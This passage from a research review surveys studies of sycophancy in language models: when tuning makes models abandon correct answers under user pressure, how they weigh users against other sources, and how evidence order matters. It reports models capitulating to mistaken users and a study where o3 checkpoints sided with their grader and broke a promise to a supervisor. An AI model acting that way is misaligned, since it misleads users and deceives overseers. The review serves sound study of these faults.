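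In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the user's or professor's opinion added 2 to 4 beyond the effect of a bare mention. Those weights would be appropriate for someone who is right 71% to 95% of the time. The released Llama model and Tülu 3 stayed close to their base models. Deference therefore exists before tuning, but in three of the five lineages, tuning added much of the deference that seems excessive.

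Some of this growth may come from a general sharpening of the model's probabilities. If tuning tripled all of a model's log-odds, its shifts in response to users would triple along with its leads, and it would flip as often as before. De Marez and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each shift by the spread of the model's leads. The correction helps explain why a model flips, but it doesn't justify the larger shift, because a user does not become more reliable when the model becomes more confident.

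Evidence from inside one model also suggests that tuning strengthens a tendency toward sycophantic agreement already present in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, in Llama 3.1 8B. Of the ten early-layer heads that contributed most to sycophantic agreement in the tuned model, seven were also among the top ten in the base model. In the later layers, nine of the ten were. The average effect of the ten strongest early heads was 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 after tuning.

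### Objections after an answer

To test capitulation, Yao and colleagues let each model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The reply gives neither a reason nor another answer. They divided the questions each model had answered correctly into five groups by the firmness of the answer.

The base models mostly kept their answers. They abandoned almost none of their firmest answers and at most 20% in every other firmness group, except Qwen2.5's two least firm groups. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. At equal firmness, every tuned checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model did.

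These results cover only three of the four base models, because the OLMo 2 base stopped replying with a letter in the second turn. The base models also resisted pushback less well on a set of two-option questions, where doubting one answer amounts to suggesting the other.

In both open recipes, models already capitulated after SFT, before training had used any comparisons between answers. The capitulation rate then rose at DPO and again at the final stage in OLMo 2, but in Tülu 3 it was highest after SFT, and DPO reduced it.

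Tuned models switched answers much more often when the user named a different one. "I think the answer is B" changed between 12% and 52% of their correct answers when it came before the question, and between 61% and 100% when it came as a reply. For most recipes, holding an answer firmly did little to prevent a switch. OLMo 2 switched on all of its firmest answers at every stage after the base model, and the released Mistral and Llama models switched on nearly all of theirs.

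Bayes' rule could justify such switches only if the user's reply were extremely strong evidence. The released Mistral model had a median lead of about 14 to 16 in its chat format. If that lead carried over to the second turn, overturning it would take a likelihood ratio of more than a million. Yao and colleagues call this behaviour compliance, because the model responds the same way whether its confidence in its answer was low or high.

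Qwen2.5 was an exception. Its released version switched on nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, and on the firmest it switched less often than its base did. Base models also switched when the user named an alternative, and the Llama base did so about half the time regardless of firmness. The base models largely did not capitulate to an objection that named no alternative.

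All of these results come from single-letter answers given without written reasoning. A model that works through the question again before replying could behave differently.

### Three open recipes, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues also followed models through training, but let them answer freely. They ran three tests on SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

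SycEval measures how often a model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one when the user objects. The model first answers a mathematical or medical question, and the user then objects in four increasingly elaborate ways, the last of which includes a citation. Perez's opinion test measures how often the model sides with a user who has described their background and views. ELEPHANT covers personal advice and scores behaviour such as validating the user or accepting the assumptions in their question. Other language models judged the answers in all three tests.

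| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
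| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so across all nine the score rose by only about 0.3 points on average. In every case, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the model did after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preferences are probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

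The ELEPHANT results support this best. Scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and SFT, then by no more than 4 at the preference stage. For opinions, the 92% figure overstates the importance of SFT, because a model with no tendency to agree would still score 50%. After SFT, Tülu 3 was 83% of the way from 50% to its later score, and preference training added the rest. OLMo 3's largest gain, 11.7 points, came in its final reinforcement learning stage, after preference training.

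Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and used it to score samples of the training text. On average, preference examples scored higher than SFT examples in OLMo 3 and about the same in the other two model families. SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

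The number of examples doesn't reliably predict their effect, though. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the contrast between chosen and rejected answers mattered more than the chosen answers alone. In Yang and colleagues' data, the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. The scores are least convincing for OLMo 3, because strengthening the direction inside that model barely changed how sycophantic its answers were.

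### Thirty lineages from early pretraining

In the largest study of this kind, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 lineages through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. Their main test uses 240 short accounts of an action that may be morally wrong. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy.

Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, using "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in the other, so every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then disagreed, challenged the verdict without naming another, or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. They measured capitulation as the probability of a changed verdict under pressure minus the probability after the neutral remark.

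That subtraction matters a lot for unfinished models. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B changed the verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark, and without the control those changes would look like capitulation.

In most lineages, capitulation to a stated opinion appeared before SFT. In OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added data containing instructions late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, it rose mostly during SFT, from 0.10 in the base model to 0.27, and reached 0.30 at release. Across 29 lineages, capitulation typically changed by 0.11 between the base and released models, rising in some and falling in others.

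The questions a model gives way on change considerably, which the average does not show. Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base. When the user disagreed about the peanut cookies, the probability of changing the verdict rose from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's assistant.

Huang and Cai tested how well earlier checkpoints predict this pattern, beyond what those checkpoints' answers without pressure already predict. In six released models with a shared base, the base explained at most 15% of the remaining variation in capitulation to a stated opinion, while each model's own DPO checkpoint explained 85% to 98%. Some of this advantage is unsurprising because the DPO checkpoint is only one stage away from the finished model. SFT also set much of the pattern. Across all kinds of pressure, the SFT checkpoint explained 53% in one version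 of OLMo 3 and 89% in another.

Five other versions of OLMo 3 were trained with reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without SFT or DPO. In these, the base model explained 33% to 94% of the pattern. SFT and preference training therefore seem to rearrange a model's weak points far more than reinforcement learning alone does. The data, objective and length of training all change together in those stages, so the study cannot show which is responsible.

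### Why base models score so differently

Yao and colleagues found that base models rarely capitulate to a bare objection, while Yang and colleagues found that base models abandon 59% to 78% of their correct answers in SycEval. These results conflict less than they seem to, because SycEval's objections include arguments and citations, which give a model more reason to reconsider, and its score does not subtract answers that would have changed without pressure. A base model would also tend to imitate written exchanges, in which a source cited against an earlier answer is often followed by a correction.

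The results also depend on the subject. Huang and Cai repeated their test with factual claims on some models. With plain speaker labels, capitulation was 0.06 in the Llama 3.1 8B base and between 0.12 and 0.25 in three assistants trained from it. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' result for the same base. At 70 billion parameters, the base scored 0.20 and the three assistants trained from it scored between 0.09 and 0.16. De Marez and colleagues found a similar reversal with size for claims in the prompt.

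Gupta and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the others. They tested base and tuned models from five families with seven misleading cues, such as a suggested answer or examples with wrong answers. Four of the base models flipped 0.2% to 3.9% as often as their tuned versions. The Llama base model flipped on 11 questions, compared with about 5,950 for its tuned version. Only the Qwen2.5 base model flipped more often than its tuned version. The researchers conclude that tuning is largely responsible for models' susceptibility to misleading cues.

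Firmness cannot explain why Gupta and colleagues' results differ from those of Yao and colleagues, who tested four of the same base models. Firmer models should flip less, and in Yao and colleagues' single-turn tests the tuned models did flip less than their bases. Prompt format may be part of the reason for the difference. Gupta and colleagues compared the number of flips, and they counted a flip only if the model had answered correctly without the cue. A base model that seldom produced the correct letter in their format would have had few chances to flip.

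A chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's, might confuse a base model that has never seen it, so Yao and colleagues ran every model with and without the template. It changed the push by at most 1.3 in any base model and did not create or remove the behaviour. But when they used plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels with the OLMo 2 base, the user's opinion lost its advantage over the professor's, so small details of presentation can change whom a base model defers to.

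### Cognitive biases before and after tuning

Research on other errors of judgement faces the same problem of attribution. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested language models for three biases known from human psychology. One is the certainty effect, a preference for a guaranteed prize over a gamble that is worth more on average. They scored each bias by how much more often a model picked the biased option in questions where the bias could operate than in control versions.

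OpenAI's base GPT-3 scored 0.00 for the certainty effect, a version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and one that also had RLHF scored 0.67. Mistral's score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 with tuning. The researchers concluded that tuning introduces such biases or amplifies them. The two tuned GPT-3 versions may differ in more than RLHF, and OpenAI did not release the training data, so RLHF may not account for the gap between their scores.

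Two years later, three of the same researchers reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo and T5, each on two sets of instruction data. They trained every combination three times with different random seeds and scored the results on 32 biases. This design tests whether biases come from the instruction data, in which case models trained on the same data should have similar biases, or from pretraining, in which case models with the same base should.

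The base model mattered more than the instruction data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which compares a model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. The score is near 0 when the groups overlap and 1 when they are completely separate. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, while grouping by instruction data gave 0.028. Both scores are low, so even models with the same base differed considerably. Assistants that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

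The two studies can both be right because they address different questions. The first found that biases grow during tuning, and the second found that the base model influences which biases grow. On the three measures reported, OLMo had almost no bias before tuning and clear biases on all three afterwards, some in the opposite direction to the human bias.

The experiment with swapped data varied only the instruction data, so it doesn't test the effect of preference training. Its finding also concerns broad patterns. Sharing a base made models' average scores on 32 biases more similar, but Huang and Cai found that knowing a model's base was little help in predicting which particular questions would make it give way.

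### Are preferences to blame?

If preferences were the main cause, capitulation should appear or grow at the preference stage. Yao and colleagues found that it grew in OLMo 2. In OLMo 3, Yang and colleagues found a small rise, and Blank and colleagues found a jump from 12% to 32%. In Tülu 3, all three groups found that it fell. They used different questions and objections, so their agreement on the direction suggests that the effect of preference training depends on the training recipe.

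How much preference training increases capitulation depends on the objection. The SFT version of OLMo 3 usually resisted the challenges that Blank and colleagues used when they found an increase, but it gave in to SycEval's objections 60.5% of the time. Preference training raised that rate by only 3.3 percentage points. A test on which the SFT model already gives in often can miss a change that a milder test would show.

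Preference training can also push two kinds of sycophancy in opposite directions, so a single sycophancy score could show no change even though both had shifted. In Tülu 3, the stage that reduced capitulation on factual questions also raised agreement with users' opinions from 84.8% to 92.0%.

The strongest evidence against blaming preferences is that both of Yao and colleagues' SFT checkpoints already capitulated to a bare objection. But preference-tuned models helped write the SFT data, so preferences could still have contributed indirectly. In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored a Stanford dataset of human preferences, which came out lower than both their SFT and their preference data. This provides little evidence about how preferences had shaped the models that wrote the SFT examples. To find out, researchers could train the same base model on two sets of SFT conversations,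 one written by people and the other by a preference-tuned assistant, and compare how often each version capitulates.

SFT also changes the effect of later preference training, because the amplification Shapira and colleagues describe depends on how often the starting model already agrees with users.

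## Weighing the user against other sources

A model might agree with a mistaken user because it favours whatever the user wants to hear, or because it gives too much weight to any assertion in its context, whoever makes it. Raters' preference for agreement would explain the first tendency more directly than the second. Researchers can distinguish the two by attributing the same claim to different people, or by changing who will read the answer.

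### The same claim from different speakers

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, did both with four frontier models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna). They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They used the wrong option that another model rated most plausible, to make the error tempting.

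The models followed the false claim no matter who made it, but they followed experts, textbooks and groups of agreeing sources far more often than they followed the user. An answer from a lookup tool was especially influential, and for most of the models it had nearly as much influence when the user merely reported it.

The researchers also told the models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often as its stated accuracy rose, which is the direction Bayes' rule requires. If a question has ten options and the source's errors fall evenly on the nine wrong ones, the source's endorsement of an option should multiply that option's odds against any other by 2.25, 9 or 81, respectively. The published results for these models are switching rates, which do not show whether the models' beliefs moved by the right amounts.

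The models still followed an unsupported claim more often when the user made it than when the user attributed it to a friend or another person. That may be deference to the user in particular, but a second-hand opinion is also slightly weaker evidence, and Jhang found that models discount hearsay even when no user's opinion is involved.

In another test, the same prompt had a professor endorsing one wrong option and the user endorsing a different one. When the models changed their answers, they switched to the professor's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. A strong tendency to agree with the user would have produced the opposite result. The professor's view reaches the model through the user's message, so a model could treat it as something the user would accept. The tool results are harder to explain that way, because they arrive through a separate channel.

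### Who sees the answer

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad then varied the audience. In one condition, they told the model that the user would see its answer and could respond. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false claim increased wrong answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

A model that ignored these instructions would give the same result, so the researchers checked for that. They asked the models who would receive the answer and added a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user saw the response. The models understood the audience condition and used it when it affected their points.

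This is good evidence that the models do not agree with users only because the user is watching, but weaker evidence about where the tendency came from. A model rewarded in training for agreeing with users could keep doing so whether or not a user was watching. The prompts in both conditions also specified that the score depended only on factual correctness, so a model that adapts its answers to whatever its grader rewards would not be expected to behave differently in the two conditions.

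### Models that side with their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that some models adapt to their grader, a behavior called reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because graders normally reward what developers and users want, so the researchers had to create a conflict between the two.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on roughly 9,000 invented documents each, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's automated grader rewards one style of code while users prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. Comparing the code that the two copies then write shows whether the model follows the grader's preference or the users'.

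The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership more often as training went on. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The choice of documents changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 early in training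 and about 68 later. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often as it did with the first set, so the gap arose because the second set suppressed the behaviour.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it has learned about the grader, a dependence the private-grader test could not detect. They used coding tasks and an automated grader, and none involved a user's mistaken factual claim, so they do not show that models agree with users to satisfy a grader. If the grader were a reward model that favoured agreement, following the grader and pleasing the user would look the same.

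Højmark and colleagues taught the grader's preferences through documents instead of stating them in the prompt because capable models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the answer they expect the tester to want. The private-grader instructions were in the prompt, so they may have had this effect. A stronger test would use invented documents to teach one copy of a model that graders reward agreement with users, and another that graders reward corrections, then compare how much each defers to users.

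### Resistance to users and to good sources

If deference to users is part of a general response to assertions, models that resist users should also resist better sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad compared how often each model changed its answer when a user endorsed another option with how often it did so when the endorsement came from a source described as trustworthy. For half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the endorsed option was correct.

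Opus 5 adopted the user's option 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's option 27% of the time, a difference of 6 percentage points. Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time, a difference of 20 points. Opus 5 deferred to users much less, but it also distinguished less between an opinion and a credible source. A test that measured only deference to users would rank Opus 5 far ahead and would not show this weakness.

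Opus 5 may have been more confident in its answers, in which case any contradiction would move it less. Whether 27% is too low depends on how confident it was in each answer. If it favored its own answer over the alternative by 200 to 1, it should keep that answer even after a source disagrees and shifts the odds by a factor of 81.

The researchers instructed models to be wary of the user's claims, and in two small open models they also tried altering internal activity directly. These changes made the models less likely to follow trustworthy sources as well as users, although the instructions mentioned only the user. Differences in firmness between models cannot explain this result, because the researchers changed the behaviour of individual models. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones, which is a problem for attempts to remove sycophancy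 alone.

### Removing a thousand weights

The same researchers looked for the connection inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected examples in which a model gave in to a user, and estimated how much each weight (one of the billions of numbers that training adjusts) contributed to those responses. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss on a response, ℓ, by approximately

−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive score means removing the weight should make the response less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set 1,000 of the highest-scoring remaining weights to zero. None of the examples they used to choose the weights involved an expert, a textbook or a tool.

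On new questions, the Llama model's rate of giving in to users fell from 57.4% to 37.5%. When users objected to the model's answer, the rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect on either rate. Scores on general tests mostly stayed close to their original values, and the model could still learn new labels from examples in the prompt.

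Removing the weights also made the Llama model respond less to reliable sources. The table shows how much weight the model gave to an assertion, measured as the average increase in the log-odds of the asserted answer.

| Assertion | Speaker | Original model | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, model initially wrong | User | 5.91 | 2.95 |
| Correct, model initially wrong | Reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 |
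| Wrong, model initially right | User | 5.59 | 3.63 |
| Wrong, model initially right | Reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 |

The original model gave far too much weight to a user who only said what they believed. Its weight of 5.59 would, on a question with four options, suit someone who is right about 99% of the time. Removal reduced this to a weight suited to someone who is right about 93% of the time, but it also made the model treat speakers nearly alike. For wrong assertions, the reliable source's advantage over the user fell from 0.90 to 0.25. In the Qwen model, the source's advantage fell only from 8.6 to 6.5.

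To check the link from the other direction, the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of models following reliable sources. This recovered 39% of the original weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples recovered 85% and 70%, while a selection based on recalling facts recovered about 1%. The two behaviours therefore share some weights, but many appear to be separate.

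The explanation may hold only for factual claims, since removing the weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise of users' work or validation of their conduct. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, also argue against a single mechanism. They studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the models' text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the modes were perfectly separable in the models' internal activity from the fourteenth layer onward and relied on different attention circuits.

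### Terse claims and detailed passages

These experiments used finished models, so they cannot show whether tuning created the tendency to follow assertions. Base models already give more weight to a professor's assertions than to an unreliable stranger's. Research on knowledge conflict, in which a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, allows a more direct comparison.

In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), Pandere, Ranka and colleagues gave three small base models and their tuned versions false statements about sports, languages, company headquarters and capital cities. One was that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. A second version put the same claim in a short passage, which added that Messi had been drafted into the NBA. The table shows how often each model followed the false claim.

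| Model family | Terse claim, base | Terse claim, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more resistant to a bare falsehood but did little to protect them from a detailed one. The detailed passage cited no source, so its influence came from invented details and repetition. Earlier research had found a similar contrast. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models in one study kept their learned answer 47% of the time when researchers swapped a name in a text, while models in another followed fluent false passages 96% of the time.

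Tuning seems to have adjusted an existing mechanism here. Pandere and colleagues found that the attention heads that determined whether a model followed its context were largely the same before and after tuning. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the context made the base models follow it 31 to 83 percentage points less often.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressing each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways. Among the 16 models they analysed, base versions were generally at least as likely as tuned ones to accept the claims. One exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version agreed with the false claims 18.1% more than its base version did.

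It made sense that models were less likely to accept a claim when it contained "might" or when the speaker attributed it to a brother, and more likely when it cited an authority. But commands to remember the claim, emotional appeals and language suited to a child were also unusually persuasive, and none of these is evidence that the claim is true. "Suppose" was persuasive too, but a model that answers within a supposition may only be following the user's request.

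### The user's turn

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, gave four open models a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. The paragraph appeared in a separate turn, labelled as either the user's or the assistant's. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer on one of the three question sets, counting only questions it could answer correctly without the paragraph.

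| Model | User's turn, base | User's turn, tuned | Assistant's turn, base | Assistant's turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.7% | 92.4% | 65.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.6% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 84.3% | 62.4% | 82.9% |

All four base models followed the assistant's turn more often than the user's. Tuning reversed this in every model except Qwen2.5, where the user's turn still gained more influence than the assistant's. Base models have no built-in speaker markers, so the researchers had to improvise labels, which may partly explain the base models' preference for the assistant's turn.

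Tuning also made every model more likely to follow a paragraph in the user's turn, whereas Pandere and colleagues found that it made models slightly less likely to follow passages. The instructions probably explain some of the difference. Han and colleagues told the models to answer "based on the document", and tuned models follow instructions better. When they added that the model should use its own knowledge if the document seemed wrong, GPT-4o adopted the misinformation about 69% less often on the same question set, so at least some of its errors had come from obeying the original instruction. The open models hardly changed, so the instruction may matter less for them.

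Tuned models could resist terse claims because they hold their own answers more firmly, without being more sceptical of what they read. Yao and colleagues found that tuning usually increased both the firmness of a model's answers and the weight it gave to a claim. A terse claim may then be too weak to overturn the tuned model's answer, while a detailed passage still overturns it.

The results are therefore compatible. Tuning strengthens a model's initial answer, makes the model more responsive to instructions and raises the influence of the user's turn. Which effect is strongest depends on how long the claim is, who makes it and what the prompt asks for. None of these three studies separated SFT from preference training, so the changes could come from either.

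### When the evidence is in the prompt

A user may also dispute evidence the model has been given. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, using 19 tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. The test used 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, whose expert authors rate their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. The models had to match the experts' rating while the user argued for one at the far end of the scale.

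The researchers gave the models up to three further texts from the assessment: a summary of the evidence, a description of research gaps, and the authors' explanation of their confidence. The table shows how often four models gave the authors' rating when the user said several researchers disagreed with it.

| Model | Claim only | Plus evidence | Plus research gaps | Plus authors' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
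| Mistral 7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

Evidence helped Mistral and Qwen2.5 resist the user, but the first two texts made Gemma and Llama more likely to give way. Some of that movement may be reasonable. The user was usually arguing for low confidence, because 76% of the claims were rated high or very high. A description of research gaps supports a lower rating, but not a drop all the way to "low" for a claim that experts rate highly.

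Larger models were not always more robust. When given only the claim, Gemma models with 1 and 4 billion parameters never gave the authors' rating under this kind of pressure, while the 270-million-parameter version gave it 54.2% of the time, exactly as often as without pressure. The smaller model's result is weak evidence of robustness, though, because a model that answered "high" to every claim would score 53.9%.

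The user's message also ended by asking the model to rate the claim accordingly, so the test mixes deferring to an opinion with following an instruction. But the last text should have made the task easy, because it describes the authors' confidence in the same standard terms as the answer options. With that text in the prompt, the largest Qwen2.5 model still gave a different rating about a third of the time when the user said researchers disagreed.

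## Recency and the order of evidence

In most tests of deference, the user's claim is the last thing the model reads before it answers. A model that gives extra weight to whatever came last would therefore look deferential even if it gave no extra weight to a claim for coming from the user. To separate the two tendencies, researchers have to change the order of the evidence while keeping its content the same.

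### The same evidence in any order

Bayes' rule adds up the weights of independent pieces of evidence, so their order doesn't affect the result. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, state that two transcripts containing the same distinct observations should lead to the same posterior, however many reports repeat those observations.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.50 to a claim about an unfamiliar river. Two people who judge the claim independently, and who are each right 80% of the time, then disagree about it. One asserts the claim, which multiplies its odds by 4, and the other denies it, which divides them by 4. The posterior should be 0.50 whoever speaks first.

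Now suppose the model halves its current log-odds before it adds each new item. If the assertion comes first, the odds rise from 1 to 4. Halving the log-odds brings the odds down to 2, and the denial then reduces them to 0.5, a probability of 0.33. If the denial comes first, the model ends at 0.67. A model with the opposite fault, called primacy, gives later items too little weight.

| Model | Assertion, then denial | Denial, then assertion |
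|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Halves the weight of the earlier item | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Halves the weight of the later item | 0.67 | 0.33 |

All three models average 0.50 over the two orders, so a study that reported only the average would miss both faults.

Sometimes the order is informative. Today's reading of a river's level predicts tomorrow's better than last week's does. A user who objects after reading the assistant's answer has seen the case against their view and still holds it, so the objection may be slightly stronger evidence than the same opinion given at the start. Instructions differ from evidence because a user's latest request should normally replace an earlier one.

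The effect of repetition can look like an effect of recency, because a claim repeated late in a conversation is both more recent and more frequent. Huang and colleagues trained two small models to give correct posteriors, then showed them eight more reports that only passed on old evidence. The models' log-odds still moved by 1.0 and 1.1 on average, although the correct change was zero.

### Who speaks last

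The tuned models in Yao and colleagues' study switched answers far more often when "I think the answer is B" came as a reply than when it came before the question. Recency could explain some of that difference, but the reply also contradicts an answer the model has just given, so the two prompts differ in more than position.

A cleaner design puts two opposing views in one prompt and varies which one is the user's and which comes last. Suppose A and B have equally good cases in a dispute. The table gives invented values for a model's log-odds of siding with A.

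| | A's account last | A's account first |
|---|---|---|
| A is the user | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| A is the other person | −0.7 | −1.3 |

Making A the user adds 2.0 in either column, and putting A's account last adds 0.6 in either row. A study that always put the user's account last would have only the 1.3 and −1.3 cells, so its estimate of deference would be 2.6, which includes the 0.6 due to order.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used this design with 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates over when to wash up. Every prompt contained both sides' full accounts. Averaged over the two orders, the log-odds of siding with a party were still higher when that party was the user, by 16.1 in Qwen2.5 7B and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. Recency cannot produce this difference, so these models favour the user. The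 size of the effect is less certain, because the models had to answer "You" or "Them", and a general preference for the word "You" would count as favouring the user. Christian and Mazor averaged over order in all their analyses of the disputes, so their results don't show how much order mattered.

*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan, 2026) framed a disagreement as a bet and varied whose answer came last. All four models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, leaned toward the last answer, and they agreed with the user more when the user's answer came last. An ordinary objection comes from the user and also comes last, so tests based on objections probably overstate how much models defer to users as such.

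### When the first item counts more

Other experiments have found little recency, or even the opposite. In the biological study that produced the calibration slopes, Igoe and colleagues gave models ten experimental results, one that strongly supported a hypothesis and nine that were neutral. They placed the strong result first, fourth, seventh or tenth and left everything else unchanged. They then subtracted the models' average belief in the hypothesis across the three later positions from their belief when the strong result came first.

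They also tested whether opposing results cancel properly. They took a supporting result, reversed the measured effect to make a refuting result of equal size, and showed the model each one alone and then both together. The weight the model gives the pair should equal the sum of the weights it gives each result alone. Because the researchers averaged over both orders of the pair, this second test measures how well a model combines evidence, not whether it favours the first or last item.

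The table gives both results in log-odds, where 0 is ideal. The Ibis0 models are versions of Qwen3 that the researchers trained further with proper scoring rules. The classifier version outputs a number directly instead of writing it as text.

| Model | Extra weight when first | Error in combining a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.16 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.05 | 0.66 |
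| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.04 | 0.22 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Ibis0, classifier | +0.23 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.06 | 0.36 |

Four of the seven models gave the strong result more weight when it came first. Two gave it slightly less, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect. Written reasoning reduced the bias toward the first item by about 0.1 in both Qwen3 and Ibis0, although the estimate for Qwen3 is imprecise. Training on a scoring rule also reduced the bias in the versions that state a probability in text. The classifier made the most accurate forecasts but had the largest bias, so neither training on a scoring rule nor accuracy guarantees that order won't matter.

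These order effects are small. Even the classifier's would move a belief only from 0.50 to 0.56. Errors in combining evidence were often much larger. Without reasoning, Qwen3's error is enough to move a belief from 0.50 to 0.85 when two results should cancel exactly.

A model can also give more weight to evidence at both ends of a sequence than to evidence in the middle. When Ibis0 answered without reasoning, the strong result had as much influence in last place as in first, so comparing only those two positions would have shown no bias.

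Speaking first can also be an advantage in debates between models. *When Order Matters* (2026) tested groups of one strong and two weak models that spoke in turn. The strong model's influence on the majority answer was 21 percentage points higher when it spoke first than when it spoke last. Part of this difference may come from the format, since every later speaker reads what the first one said.

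### Evidence that builds up

Order can matter in ways other than a bias toward the first or last item. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, showed models a few points on an unknown curve, one at a time, and had them predict the rest without written reasoning. The models' confidence, measured from token probabilities, fell at first and later recovered. It reached its minimum sooner when the most informative points came first.

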